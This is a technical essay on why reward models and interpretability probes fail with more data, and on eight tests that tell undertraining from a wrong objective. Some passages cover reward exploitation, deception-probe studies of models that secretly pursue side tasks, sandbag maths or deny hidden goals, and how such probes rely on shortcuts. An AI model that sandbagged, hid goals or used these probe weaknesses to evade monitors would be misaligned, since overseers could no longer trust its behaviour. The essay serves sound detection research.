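A reward model learns from people's judgements of outputs like those it will later score, so more judgements often make it better. But some reward models get worse when they train longer on the same comparisons, and others keep a fault even after training on thousands or even millions of new ones.

Most preference data come in pairs. A rater reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks one response, y₁, over the other, y₂. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over all pairs of

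−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here σ(d) is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice when the chosen response scores d points higher. This probability is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. If raters pick one response over another 73% of the time, the loss over many such comparisons is lowest when the model scores the first response 1 point higher.

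The question here is whether a reward model itself improves with more data or training. A separate problem arises when a language model is trained harder against a fixed reward model. The language model typically improves at first and then gets worse, because it finds outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Overfitting after one pass

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can start to rise after one pass over the training data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the rise to responses that the dataset rarely compares.

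Suppose response A deserves a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, so raters would pick A 73% of the time, but the dataset compares them only once. Whichever response won, the training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the two scores apart for as long as it runs.

| Winner's lead | Training loss | Loss on fresh comparisons if A won | Loss on fresh comparisons if B won |
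|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 3.66 |

Even if the rater made the likelier choice, the loss on fresh comparisons soon rises above its starting value.

Now suppose the dataset compares A 1,000 times with a third response that also deserves a 0. Both outcomes occur hundreds of times, so A's lead over the third response settles near 1. But B had a 27% chance of winning its only comparison with A, and if it won, B eventually gets the highest score of the three.

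Stopping early prevents this. If all scores start equal, the first gradient step moves each one in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A has about 460 more wins than losses and B has at most one more, so A has the highest score after that step. B overtakes A only if training continues.

Zhu and colleagues propose fixing this by updating the labels during training. The winning response's label starts at 1. After each pass, the method replaces the label with a weighted average of its old value and the probability the reward model now gives that response. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores reach the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the scores barely move, so the model's probability stays near 0.5 and the label falls toward it. Once the two match, training no longer pushes the scores apart. Training still has to be stopped at some point, because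 in the paper's analysis the method can settle only where all scores are equal.

The researchers tested this on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the test loss with softened labels kept falling. The procedure also restored the best checkpoint after every pass, which may explain part of that fall. The labels came from a larger reward model and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they contained no systematic errors.

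The true scores minimise the reward model's loss on fresh data, and the estimated scores converge to them as comparisons accumulate. The error therefore comes from noise, as in the linear regression example, and not from the loss function, which Zhu and colleagues blame for handling rare comparisons badly. New comparisons reduce the error, while repeated passes over the old ones increase it.

### Accurate on the test set, wrong in use

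In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reward models did well on fresh comparisons but still rewarded the wrong behaviour, which noise can't explain. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that feed a patient, reach for a target or scratch an itch. They took a controller trained on each task's true reward, added random actions to get runs of varying quality, and used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a new controller on the reward model's scores.

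| Training pairs | Feeding: test accuracy | Feeding: success | Reaching: test accuracy | Reaching: success | Scratching: test accuracy | Scratching: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 4.0% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 96.2% | 5.3% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| Controller trained on the true reward | – | 99.0% | – | 82.7% | – | 97.0% |

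With the largest datasets, the reward models also gave these poor controllers higher scores than they gave the controllers trained on the true reward (277 versus 124 in the feeding task). The poor controllers had therefore learned to score well, and their poor performance came from errors in the reward models.

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards relative to the face instead of moving it closer to the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon past the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with success, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

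Tien and colleagues take the high test accuracy as evidence that the reward models had enough data and capacity. They attribute the failures to spurious correlations and gaps in what the training runs covered. In the feeding task, the right rule and the wrong one agree on nearly all the training runs, so the objective is nearly underdetermined. The datasets were also less varied than their size suggests, since the 52,326 pairs are all possible pairings of 324 runs.

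More data helped with feeding, but not enough. It seems to have fixed the reward model for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. That reward model scored the wrong controller above the right one when trained on 780 pairs, but ranked them correctly when trained on 52,326. The researchers attribute the controller's remaining failures to its own training.

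Changing the reward model's inputs sometimes worked better than adding preference pairs. Removing joint angles and speeds greatly improved performance on the reaching task. On the scratching task, larger datasets and larger models both failed, but adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch sharply improved performance.

### Why low error doesn't guarantee low regret

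A policy is a language model or controller trained on a reward model's scores, and its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best available policy. A reward model with a tiny average error can still cause large regret, because the optimised policy's outputs may be very different from the training data.

Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. For each output, let w be how often the policy produces it divided by how often it appears in the training distribution, and let C be the average of w² over that distribution. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

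average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √(C · L)

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound from the same two quantities and describes C as an amplification factor. More data of the same kind can lower L, but C depends on which responses the policy produces.

Suppose good responses are worth 1, and one response in 10,000 is of an odd kind that is worth 0 but scores 2. If the model scores everything else correctly, L is only 0.0004. A policy that maximises the score will produce only the odd kind, so C is 10,000, the average error is √4 = 2, and the policy loses all the reward it could have earned. If the odd kind were one in a million, L would be a hundred times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

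An auditor who only sorts outputs has a similar problem. A batch of 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the odd kind, which would rank at the top of the list.

Enough comparisons from the same source will correct the odd response's score, but only if that response sometimes appears there. The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's outputs, which Tien and colleagues tried in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest controller, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and trained both the reward model and the controller further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the controller still performed poorly.

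This is surprising, because the new comparisons should have penalised the bad behaviour directly. The reward model may have stayed close to its earlier solution because each round continued from the old weights, or each round of training may have been too short. Retraining a reward model from scratch on all the collected comparisons would help distinguish these two explanations.

A reward model can also seem better than it is if people judge it by the policy that trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) describes failures that appear when someone uses a finished reward model to train a new policy from random starting weights. An auditor who reuses someone else's reward model faces a similar risk, because the new use may involve outputs that the original training never produced.

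### Which abilities improve with 15 million comparisons

The robot datasets were small and artificial. For language models, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. It trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in a single pass over these pairs.

Whether more data helped depended on what the test measured. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written replies that contain an error or miss the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a definite right answer, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all the tests. The 7-billion model improved only weakly on some and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science questions, and the 1.5-billion model didn't improve on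 any. On tests of subjective preference, the loss levelled off early or rose at every size.

More data also made the reward models rely less on answer length. Early in training, they were correct on 82% of the pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which people had chosen the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly throughout training, while accuracy on the first stayed about the same. People do prefer longer answers on average, but the reward models' predictions followed length more closely than people's votes did. This excess reliance was due to undertraining, since reducing it lowered the loss. Training for only one pass over the data may also have helped, because a model that sees each exception once has little chance to memorise it.

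Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective scores stalled because their reward models had become less sensitive to style than the tests were. To check this, they had the reward models pick the best of 256 responses, and an AI judge graded their picks. On AlpacaEval, where the judge chooses the better output, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million pairs. The responses it picked became shorter over training, so whether its scores got worse depended partly on how much the judge favored long answers.

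Style can't be the whole explanation. On one subjective test with carefully controlled expert ratings, correcting for style hardly changed the results, yet the loss still didn't fall with more data. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect that forum votes conflict with the test ratings in other ways.

If so, the labels are the problem, and a small number of better-matched ones should help. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, starting either from the ordinary language model or from the version trained on forum votes. The model that started from the ordinary version agreed with chatbot users' choices 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the one that started from the forum-vote version. On mathematics, the figures were 69.9% and 77.2%. The advantage mostly shrank when the fine-tuning set had 800,000 pairs. Training on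 forum votes had therefore taught the model something useful about subjective quality, even though its scores on subjective tests had stalled during that training.

### Cleaner labels or more labels

Forum votes at least record real choices, but many public preference datasets have labels from language models or little quality control. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs. In an experiment on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, high-quality starting set didn't improve the reward model. When the team filtered the pairs first, the model's scores kept rising as they added data.

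The filtering began with human annotators, who could use search engines, run code and consult other AI models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models, given similar human-labelled examples, then labelled more pairs. At the largest scale, the team kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models trained on the earlier data, and had language models relabel some of the rest.

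The quality of the checking mattered greatly. In one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment compared different ways for annotators to work.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
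| Also search, code execution and other tools | 74.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more data helps only if its quality is high. Their results suggest that the labels were at fault, but don't establish what kind of errors they contained. Purely random errors should mostly average out over 12 million pairs, so the flat result suggests that many errors were systematic or that the extra pairs taught little of what the benchmarks test. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score further, from 85.8 to 88.6. This gain doesn't show which kind of error was involved, because the filter had picked out pairs whose labels looked wrong, and reversing a wrong label helps whether the error was random or systematic.

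### Labels for individual steps of reasoning

The source of the errors is clearer for process reward models, which score each reasoning step instead of the whole answer. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. A language model continues the reasoning from a given step several times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

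Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that this measures whether the model that writes the continuations can still succeed, which is a different thing from whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail after a correct step, and a strong one may notice an error and recover. Suppose a step is wrong but the model recovers 10% of the time. With 8 continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is

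1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

and with 16 it is 81%. Generating more continuations therefore makes this particular mistake more common, although it reduces the opposite mistake of rejecting correct steps.

Ding and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 3,400 examples. The labelling model marked correct steps as wrong mainly on questions it usually failed. When it found an error on a question it could usually solve, it tended to place the error too late. These mistakes depend on the question and on the labelling model's abilities, so they are at least partly systematic, and more labels of the same kind won't remove them. The researchers nevertheless describe them all as noise, which reward models quickly overfit.

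Their fix keeps questions that the labelling model can usually solve and softens the labels just before the first detected error. If the model solves a question 80% of the time from the beginning but only 20% of the time after a certain step, that step gets a label of 0.25 instead of 1. With about 100,000 examples labelled by a small model, the reward model performed about as well as one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. With 197,000 examples from three models it did better, and performance kept improving as they added data.

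Other work on automatic step labels has broadly similar findings. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than labels from people or language model judges, and that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can help.

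In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 3.17 million automatically labelled steps from problems that involve images, then tested the models against human labels. Performance rose quickly with the first part of the data and then levelled off. Training on a random quarter of the data for four passes, to match the number of updates in a full run, led to slight overfitting. But for one model, a selected tenth of the data matched the full set after 50 updates. The selection favoured pieces of reasoning that contained both correct and incorrect steps, and in which the steps labelled correct had usually led to the right answer.

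Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is noise in the training updates, and support this with a bound on the excess loss of the form

a/√N + b/√T

where N is the number of examples, T is the number of updates, and noisy labels make b larger. In this account, enough data and training would eventually remove the error, but only because it treats wrong labels as random flips. The success of the selected tenth is compatible with either random or systematic mistakes, because the selection removes many doubtful labels and also makes each update more informative.

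### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's tendencies can survive the preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preferences, but the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based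 one scored "Love" highest. The original language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

To see how much data it takes to remove this gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking without closing. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the final gap was smaller with more pairs, and about 100,000 were enough to largely remove it. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, but the early plateau suggests that the new comparisons mattered more.

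The same amount of preference data was not enough for every base model. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured words about relationships even more strongly than those built from Gemma, and still differed from the other two groups after 100,000 preference pairs. Two reward models from other developers, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

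Christian and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining, which uses vastly more data than preference training does. The starting point clearly matters, since the preference data and settings were the same. Preference training probably lets the differences persist because few ordinary comparisons depend on whether freedom is better than love, and reward models that disagree about this can fit the rest of the data about equally well. If so, closing the gap should take far fewer examples when the comparisons directly involve these values. The researchers didn't test this, and they warn that correcting many values at once may take more data than correcting one.

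## How can one tell undertraining from a wrong objective?

In most of the cases so far, researchers learned why a tool failed by trying a repair, but an auditor deciding whether to pay for another 100,000 labels would like to know sooner. Eight tests can help. The first needs only saved checkpoints and the last may need a dozen full training runs, so it makes sense to run them in order and stop when the answer is clear. Here, "wrong objective" covers both misspecified and underdetermined objectives, because more data of the same kind fixes neither.

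### Plot three curves together

The auditor plots the training loss, the loss on fresh examples from the same source, and the target metric, all against the amount of data or training. The labels used to compute the target metric must not share the training labels' mistakes.

| Training loss | Loss on fresh examples | Target metric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Improving | Undertraining |
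| Falling | Rising | Getting worse | Overfitting, which regularisation or new examples should reduce |
| High and flat | High and flat | Poor | The tool is too small, or training is stuck |
| Falling | Falling | Getting worse | Wrong objective, flawed metric or temporary decline |

Ng warns that a flat objective curve often doesn't show whether training has finished, and a run ten times as long may not settle the question. Comparing training error with test error is more informative. If even the training error is too high, more examples won't help, because a larger training set is usually harder to fit. In Stanford's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, a recording of the same advice, Ng describes teams that spent six months on improvements this check would have ruled out.

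The auditor should also split the metric by type of case. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the model told without instruction. For the smaller of two models, 271 of 2,979 deceptive test responses were uninstructed. If the detector scored 0.98 on instructed lies and 0.60 on uninstructed ones, its pooled score would be about 0.95. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 on the uninstructed lies would then lower the pooled score by less than 0.01.

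### Repeat the training with new random seeds

The auditor trains several copies of the tool on the same data with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples. The auditor then plots each copy's loss on fresh examples against its score on the target metric.

If the copies with lower loss also do better on the metric, the objective is a useful guide and better optimisation should help. If they do worse, the objective is probably misspecified. If the copies have nearly the same loss but very different metrics, the objective is underdetermined. Five copies are enough when the pattern is clear, because if loss and metric were unrelated, the copies would fall into one particular order only once in 120 times.

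A linear probe with a ridge penalty reaches the same solution from every seed because its loss has a single minimum, so the auditor can vary the data sample instead of the seed. *Telling FIBS* used ten random samples at each data size below the full set. The variation in results across samples also shows how much of a change in the metric could be chance.

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence, because every run may have settled in the same basin while a better solution with lower loss exists.

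### Test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can collect cases where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For a reward model that may favour length, these are pairs where the shorter response is better. The auditor then trains the tool on increasing amounts of data and plots its accuracy on these cases alone.

A rising curve means the tool is learning the exceptions, so more data should help. The 15 million forum comparisons, for example, reduced reward models' reliance on length. A falling curve, especially one that drops below chance, means more data is strengthening the shortcut. A flat curve suggests the data barely distinguishes the shortcut from the right answer.

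*Telling FIBS* reports that deception probes on three large models improved with more training data. The researchers trained probes on 3,000 to 153,000 conversations and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent secretly pursues a side task. Every sample contained equal numbers from 28 families of data, so quantity changed while variety stayed the same. Performance was still improving at the largest size, which is good evidence that the probes trained on fewer conversations were undertrained.

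The team had already removed some obvious shortcuts. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the data include both true and false replies after both honest and dishonest first answers. As a result, neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the first answer reveals the label.

A probe can pass tests for several shortcuts and still rely on another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on data where true answers tended to be less likely and less compliant than false ones. On the model Gemma 4, one probe from earlier work was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for such confounders. In a further test, where the answers shared a persona, the probe's AUROC was 0.171, meaning it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

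### Remove or shuffle the real input

Some tools score well without using the input they are supposed to read. To check an activation oracle for this, the auditor can replace the activations it is given with those from a randomly chosen example, or leave them out. If the answers are just as accurate, the oracle is relying on the question or on its own knowledge.

Activations are a probe's only input, so shuffling them always reduces it to chance. A classifier trained on the text alone is a more useful comparison. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81, and a text-only classifier reached 0.78. The text-only classifier therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the probe's advantage over chance. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raised its AUROC by 0.037, so the activations did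 add some information. After the paper's controls, the probe's own AUROC was 0.73.

*Why2Speak* (2026) also trains probes on randomly shuffled labels. Such a probe should score at chance on fresh examples. A higher score means the evaluation leaks information, for example because the researchers chose the best layer by its test score.

Another way to rule out text as the source of a probe's signal is to hold the text constant. *Telling FIBS* compares two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although only one has it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a probe still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

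To tell whether a tool is undertrained, the auditor should measure how much its output depends on its input at several checkpoints. If this dependence grows as training continues, the tool may only need more training. If it shrinks, the tool is probably lowering its loss by guessing from other cues. But dependence on the input doesn't show that the tool uses the right part of it, since an oracle that reads activations may use them only to recover nearby text.

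### Look for the missing answer inside the tool

When a tool fails to report something, the auditor can train a small probe on true labels to look for the answer in both the activations the tool receives and the tool's own activations.

If the answer isn't in the input, neither more training nor a new objective will produce it. *Telling FIBS* describes a model fine-tuned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and deny it. A deception probe scored 0.63 on its denials, and 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that without such an example the model may not have believed it had the goal of doing badly, in which case its denials were not lies.

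If the answer is in the input but not in the tool's internal activations, the tool has discarded it. The tool may be undertrained or too small, or its objective may not reward keeping the information. If the answer is in the activations but missing from the output, training has probably taught the tool not to report it, as with the oracles that had blind spots for secret words.

A probe works directly on the audited model's activations, so one only needs to check whether the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also trained a separate probe for each of its ten test sets, using part of that set. These probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while the standard deception probe averaged 0.689. A linear probe could therefore separate the examples, and the standard probe had learned the wrong direction for many of them.

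High scores of this kind are an upper limit, because a probe trained and tested on parts of the same dataset may use that dataset's shortcuts. It may also work out an answer from clues that the tool never combined.

### Start from a good solution

The next test requires a version of the tool that already works, at least on some cases. The auditor can get one by training a copy on a few hundred carefully checked labels, or by building synthetic data with known features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for sparse autoencoders. The auditor then trains this version further with the ordinary objective and data.

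If the loss falls while the metric gets worse, the objective leads away from the good solution. If the tool stays good, the good solution is at least a local minimum, and ordinary training may fail to find it. If the metric drifts while the loss hardly changes, the objective is underdetermined.

A high learning rate can move a tool away from a good solution even when the objective is right. Restarting an optimiser such as Adam can do the same, because it loses the records of earlier steps that it uses to adjust its step sizes. The auditor should therefore start with small steps and check that the loss falls steadily from the start. If the loss jumps and then recovers at a different solution, that is weak evidence about whether the objective is right.

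If training starts from a good solution and stays there, that is weaker evidence about the objective than if it leaves, because a good solution can be a local minimum and still have a higher loss than a bad one elsewhere. The reverse experiment, which starts training from a deliberately bad solution, shows which faults the objective can correct, as in the experiment that gave an NLA false summaries.

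### Compare the loss at the good and found solutions

The auditor can also compute the training objective on the same fresh examples for the good version of the tool, L(θ*), and for the version that ordinary training found, L(θ̂). If L(θ*) is lower, the problem is in the training; otherwise, it is in the objective. Both values must include every term that training used, such as penalties on large weights.

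Evaluating two versions takes little compute, but the comparison is fair only if the good version has been optimised as much as the bad one. A rough version may have a high loss for reasons unrelated to what the auditor cares about. A rough version is enough for the previous test because further training refines it.

Ng's "optimization verification test" applies a version of this comparison to single outputs. Suppose a speech recogniser is given a recording of "I love machine learning" and outputs "I love robots". The recogniser scores possible transcripts and searches for the one with the highest score. If the correct transcript scores higher than the output, the search failed. Otherwise, the scores are wrong. Ng recommends repeating this test on many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If wrong scores cause 95% of the errors, even a perfect search could remove only about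 5% of them.

For a computer-controlled helicopter, Ng adds an earlier check. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault, and it is too early to compare the controller's score with a human pilot's. Similarly, an auditor should first check whether a tool performs badly on examples like its training data. If it fails only on other kinds of examples, the training data may be the problem.

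### Search errors in machine translation

Research on machine translation shows what can happen when the optimiser improves but the objective stays the same. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes search errors, where the procedure misses the most probable translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

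The usual procedure, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced it with an exact search. Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so their search could safely drop any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

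| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one partial translation | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Keep ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary search worked well only because it usually failed to find these translations. An auditor who saw only the first two rows might have concluded that a better search would keep improving the results.

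Dividing each score by the translation's length restored normal lengths. But on a subset of the sentences, exact search with this change scored 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search without it. The new objective was much better but still not right. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extends exact search to the several most probable translations, which shows more about a model's errors than the top one alone.

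The scores in this example come from a trained model, so a wrong score can result from undertraining at an earlier stage. A larger translation model preferred the empty translation about half as often, for 25.8% of the sentences. Similarly, when a language model exploits a reward model, the reward is the wrong objective for the language model, but the reward model may only need more comparisons.

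### The dispute over posterior collapse

Researchers disagreed for years about a similar question in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an example x, such as a picture or a sentence, into a short random code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z. Training maximises a quantity called the ELBO:

ELBO = average log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the KL term, measures how far q(z|x), the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for x, is from p(z), a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on x. It is zero when the two are the same. In posterior collapse, the encoder produces p(z) for every example, so the code carries no information about x.

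Most papers attributed posterior collapse to the ELBO's KL term, since collapse reduces that term to zero. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that the KL term can't be the whole explanation. In a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the data's log-likelihood, which has no KL term.

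Fixing the amount of noise the decoder assumes in the data can make the objective wrong. In an experiment on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the noise was fixed at the best level for a code with 50 dimensions. Adding dimensions raised the likelihood at first, but beyond about 200 it fell, so a partly collapsed solution scored better than one that used every dimension.

When a deeper VAE learned the noise level, the starting value still mattered. With a starting value of 10, 74% of the code's dimensions collapsed and the ELBO was −1,022. With a starting value of 1, 48% collapsed and the ELBO was better, at −1,011, so the first run had missed an available improvement. With a starting value of 0.01, only 23% collapsed, but the ELBO was worse than in either other run, at −1,031. A researcher who wanted as little collapse as possible could not have relied on the ELBO to choose between these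 runs.

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, separate five kinds of collapse. Four are properties of the objective's best solution, and one of these is harmless because the VAE switches off only dimensions it doesn't need. The fifth occurs when training gets stuck in a bad local minimum. As evidence that this can happen, they report that deeper autoencoders without a KL term reconstructed their data less accurately than shallower ones. A deeper network can usually represent whatever a shallower one can, so the likely cause is poor optimisation.

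In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), He, Spokoyny and colleagues suggested that the encoder learns too slowly early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore the code. Their fix updates the encoder many times for each decoder update and leaves the objective unchanged. The table gives the loss (the negative ELBO) for two collections of text, averaged over five random restarts. The runs in the last two rows gave the KL term less weight early in training.

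| Training method | Yahoo: loss | Yahoo: KL term | Yelp: loss | Yelp: KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 329.1 | 0.0 | 358.5 | 0.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 329.8 | 5.6 | 357.9 | 3.4 |
| Extra encoder updates, gradual KL term | 328.4 | 5.7 | 357.2 | 3.8 |
| Separate refinement of each code, gradual KL term | 327.8 | 5.2 | 356.2 | 2.8 |

On Yelp, the second row alone shows that ordinary training missed a better solution. On Yahoo, the second row suggests that it did not, because the solution that uses the code has a higher loss than the collapsed one. But the last two rows show that it did, because their solutions use the code and have a lower loss than the collapsed one.

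One good solution with a lower loss than the solution training found is enough to show that training fell short. If the good solution has a higher loss, the objective ranks that particular pair wrongly, but a better-optimised good solution may still have a lower loss. New random seeds would not have revealed the undertraining here, because ordinary training collapsed in every restart.

The same experiments bear on the test of starting from a good solution. When Lucas et al. raised the KL term's weight gradually from zero, collapse typically returned once ordinary training resumed. He et al. saw the same result on Yahoo when they raised the weight over ten passes through the data, but when they raised it over 120,000 steps, the VAE was still using its code at the end. So if further training moves a tool away from a good solution, it is worth trying again from a better-trained one.

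### Change only the objective, then only the data

The test that takes the most compute is a controlled experiment with four versions of the tool: the original, one with a new objective, one with new data, and one with both. All four get the same number of examples and training steps. With three seeds each, this takes 12 training runs, plus some tuning of the learning rate for each version.

If changing the objective helps and more training on the old one does not, the old objective was probably wrong. But a new loss term can also help the optimiser, as the repair for dead concepts in the Predictive Concept Decoder may have done. If the model trained with the new term also has a lower loss on the old objective than the original model, the original was undertrained.

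The new objective must also change which solution is best. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trained probes with cross-entropy and with the squared error of the predicted probability, and got AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.811, respectively. Both losses are lowest when the probe gives the true probability of each label. Switching between them can't correct wrong labels or remove a shortcut, so the similar scores don't show whether either fault is present.

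If the tool improves only with the new data, the old data lacked something. This can still be a fault in the objective, because training minimises the average loss over its examples, and a new mixture changes that average. To test for undertraining, the auditor needs another version of the tool, trained with more examples from the old source. Varying parts of the data separately also helps, as in the study of 2,000 deception probes. That study found that instructions matter far more than facts, and the result held on a second, larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

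| Test | Suggests undertraining | Suggests a wrong objective | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plot both losses and the metric | All three still improving | Both losses fall while the metric gets worse | A temporary decline or a flawed metric |
| 2. Use new random seeds | Lower loss goes with a better metric | Lower loss goes with a worse metric, or equal losses with very different metrics | All seeds sharing one bad basin |
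| 3. Add data and test where the shortcut misleads | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls or stays flat | Shortcuts nobody has thought of |
| 4. Remove or shuffle the input | The tool depends on it more as training continues | The tool depends on it less | Use of the wrong part of the input |
| 5. Look for the answer inside the tool | The input contains it but the tool doesn't yet | The tool contains it but doesn't report it | A probe with its own shortcut |
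| 6. Start from a good solution | The tool stays good | The loss falls and the metric gets worse | A good local minimum with a higher loss |
| 7. Compare losses | The good solution has the lower loss | The good solution has an equal or higher loss | A better-optimised good solution |
| 8. Change the objective or data alone | More of the old data helps, or the new version also has a lower old loss | Only a new objective or a new mixture helps | Side effects of the change on optimisation |

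### A worked diagnosis of a deception probe

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor trains a small neural-network probe to detect lies in an assistant's activations. In the training data, 95% of the lies follow an instruction to lie, and 95% of the honest answers follow no such instruction. The probe could therefore learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

The target metric is AUROC on 1,000 hand-checked conversations. Half contain a lie, and an instruction to lie appears in half of the conversations with a lie and half of those without one. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one lie and one honest answer, in which the probe scores the lie higher. The shortcut helps in the quarter of pairs where only the lie comes after an instruction to lie, misleads in the quarter where only the honest answer does, and makes no difference in the remaining half.

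| Measurement (invented) | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Loss on fresh examples | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AUROC where the shortcut helps | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AUROC where it makes no difference | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| AUROC where it misleads | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

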